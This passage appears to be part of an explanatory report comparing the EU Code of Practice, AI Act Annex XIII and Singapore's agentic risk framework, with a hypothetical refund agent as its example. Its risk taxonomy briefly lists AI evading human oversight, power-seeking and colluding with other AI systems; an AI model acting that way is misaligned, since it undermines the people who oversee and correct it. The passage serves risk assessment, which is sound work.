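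Replacing a model with a weaker one should also prompt a new assessment. Under the Code of Practice, a developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to one already assessed if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. For the refund agent, a lower score would be a warning, because switching from the stronger model to the weaker one would increase the average loss from mistakes tenfold.

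### What the EU and Singapore frameworks examine

Official frameworks cover different parts of this procedure because they serve different assessors. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the EU's code to give developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

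Samwald and colleagues divide the sources of risk into model capabilities, model propensities, and affordances together with other features of the setting. The 14 capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-term planning and evading human oversight. The ten propensities include unreliable performance, power-seeking and colluding with other AI systems. The 13 affordances and other features include access to tools and the number of users. A developer therefore has to consider both the model's ability to use tools, which is a capability, and its access to them, which is an affordance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this broader search for risks as an advance on current company practice.

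The Code gives capability the larger role when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define risk levels in terms of capabilities and may add propensities or other measures. This is partly because a developer can test a model before release but can only predict most of the tools customers will connect. Samwald and colleagues state that the safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, though developers should consider foreseeable software and computing resources. A developer following the Code would therefore not assess the shop's €50 cap or its email tool.

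Annex XIII of the AI Act has a narrower purpose. It contains criteria that the European Commission uses when deciding whether to designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, alongside the Act's threshold for training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains this part of the Act, gives examples of the criteria:

- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business users and end users;
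- the types of input and output the model handles;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it has access to.

Including tools and users lets the Commission consider more than what the weights can do. But designation only determines which developers have extra duties, not whether a particular agent is safe to deploy. According to the recital, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market or in use, so deployers have a reason to keep testing.

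Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, is the closest of the three to the shop's problem. Its authors, at Singapore's government technology agency and a university, wrote it for organisations that build or deploy agents. An assessor examines three elements:

- components, which are the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory;
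- design, which covers how agents work together, what each may access and how people monitor them;
- capabilities, in the framework's sense of actions the system can take by itself.

The framework groups actions instead of reviewing every tool, because many tools do the same thing and one tool may do several things. For each element, the assessor considers how the agent could fail, how an outsider could manipulate it and how a tool could malfunction. They then rate the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. An organisation sets a minimum score for impact and another for likelihood, and applies controls to the risks that reach both minimums.

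In one example with two hypothetical agents, a research agent that searches the web has 38 applicable risks. Ten are serious and likely enough to need action, and the framework links them to 17 controls. A coding agent that can also run code and manage files has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need action. The difference is partly due to the coding agent's wider access and partly to its company's stricter threshold for action.

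| | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Annex XIII | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Developers of the most advanced models | European Commission | Organisations building or deploying agents |
| What they decide | Whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable | Whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk | Which controls an agent needs |
| Model's ability | Tests with strong elicitation | Training data, types of input and output, autonomy | The model as one component of the agent |
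| Access and setting | Tools, computing, oversight, users and more | Tools, scalability, users | Tools, access controls, monitoring, possible actions |

Neither the Code nor the Singapore framework would be enough for the shop alone. A developer's tests can inform the shop's estimate of the model's ceiling, while the Singapore framework would lead it to examine refunds, records and email. But the framework has no separate step for measuring the model's skill. Developers can declare on a form that an agent can plan, for example, without measuring how well it plans. Two shops with the same tools but models of very different ability could therefore fill in much the same list.

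The Singapore framework also deals with combinations only at the end, as one of the risks that may remain after an organisation has applied its controls. The organisation could check for combinations earlier by applying Spera's method to the list of actions.

The research agent's company acts on risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This threshold is another weakness, and it matters most for catastrophic harm, because a risk with the highest impact score, 5, but a likelihood of 3 would need no specific control. An assessor can correct this by examining every risk with an impact score of 5, however unlikely it seems.
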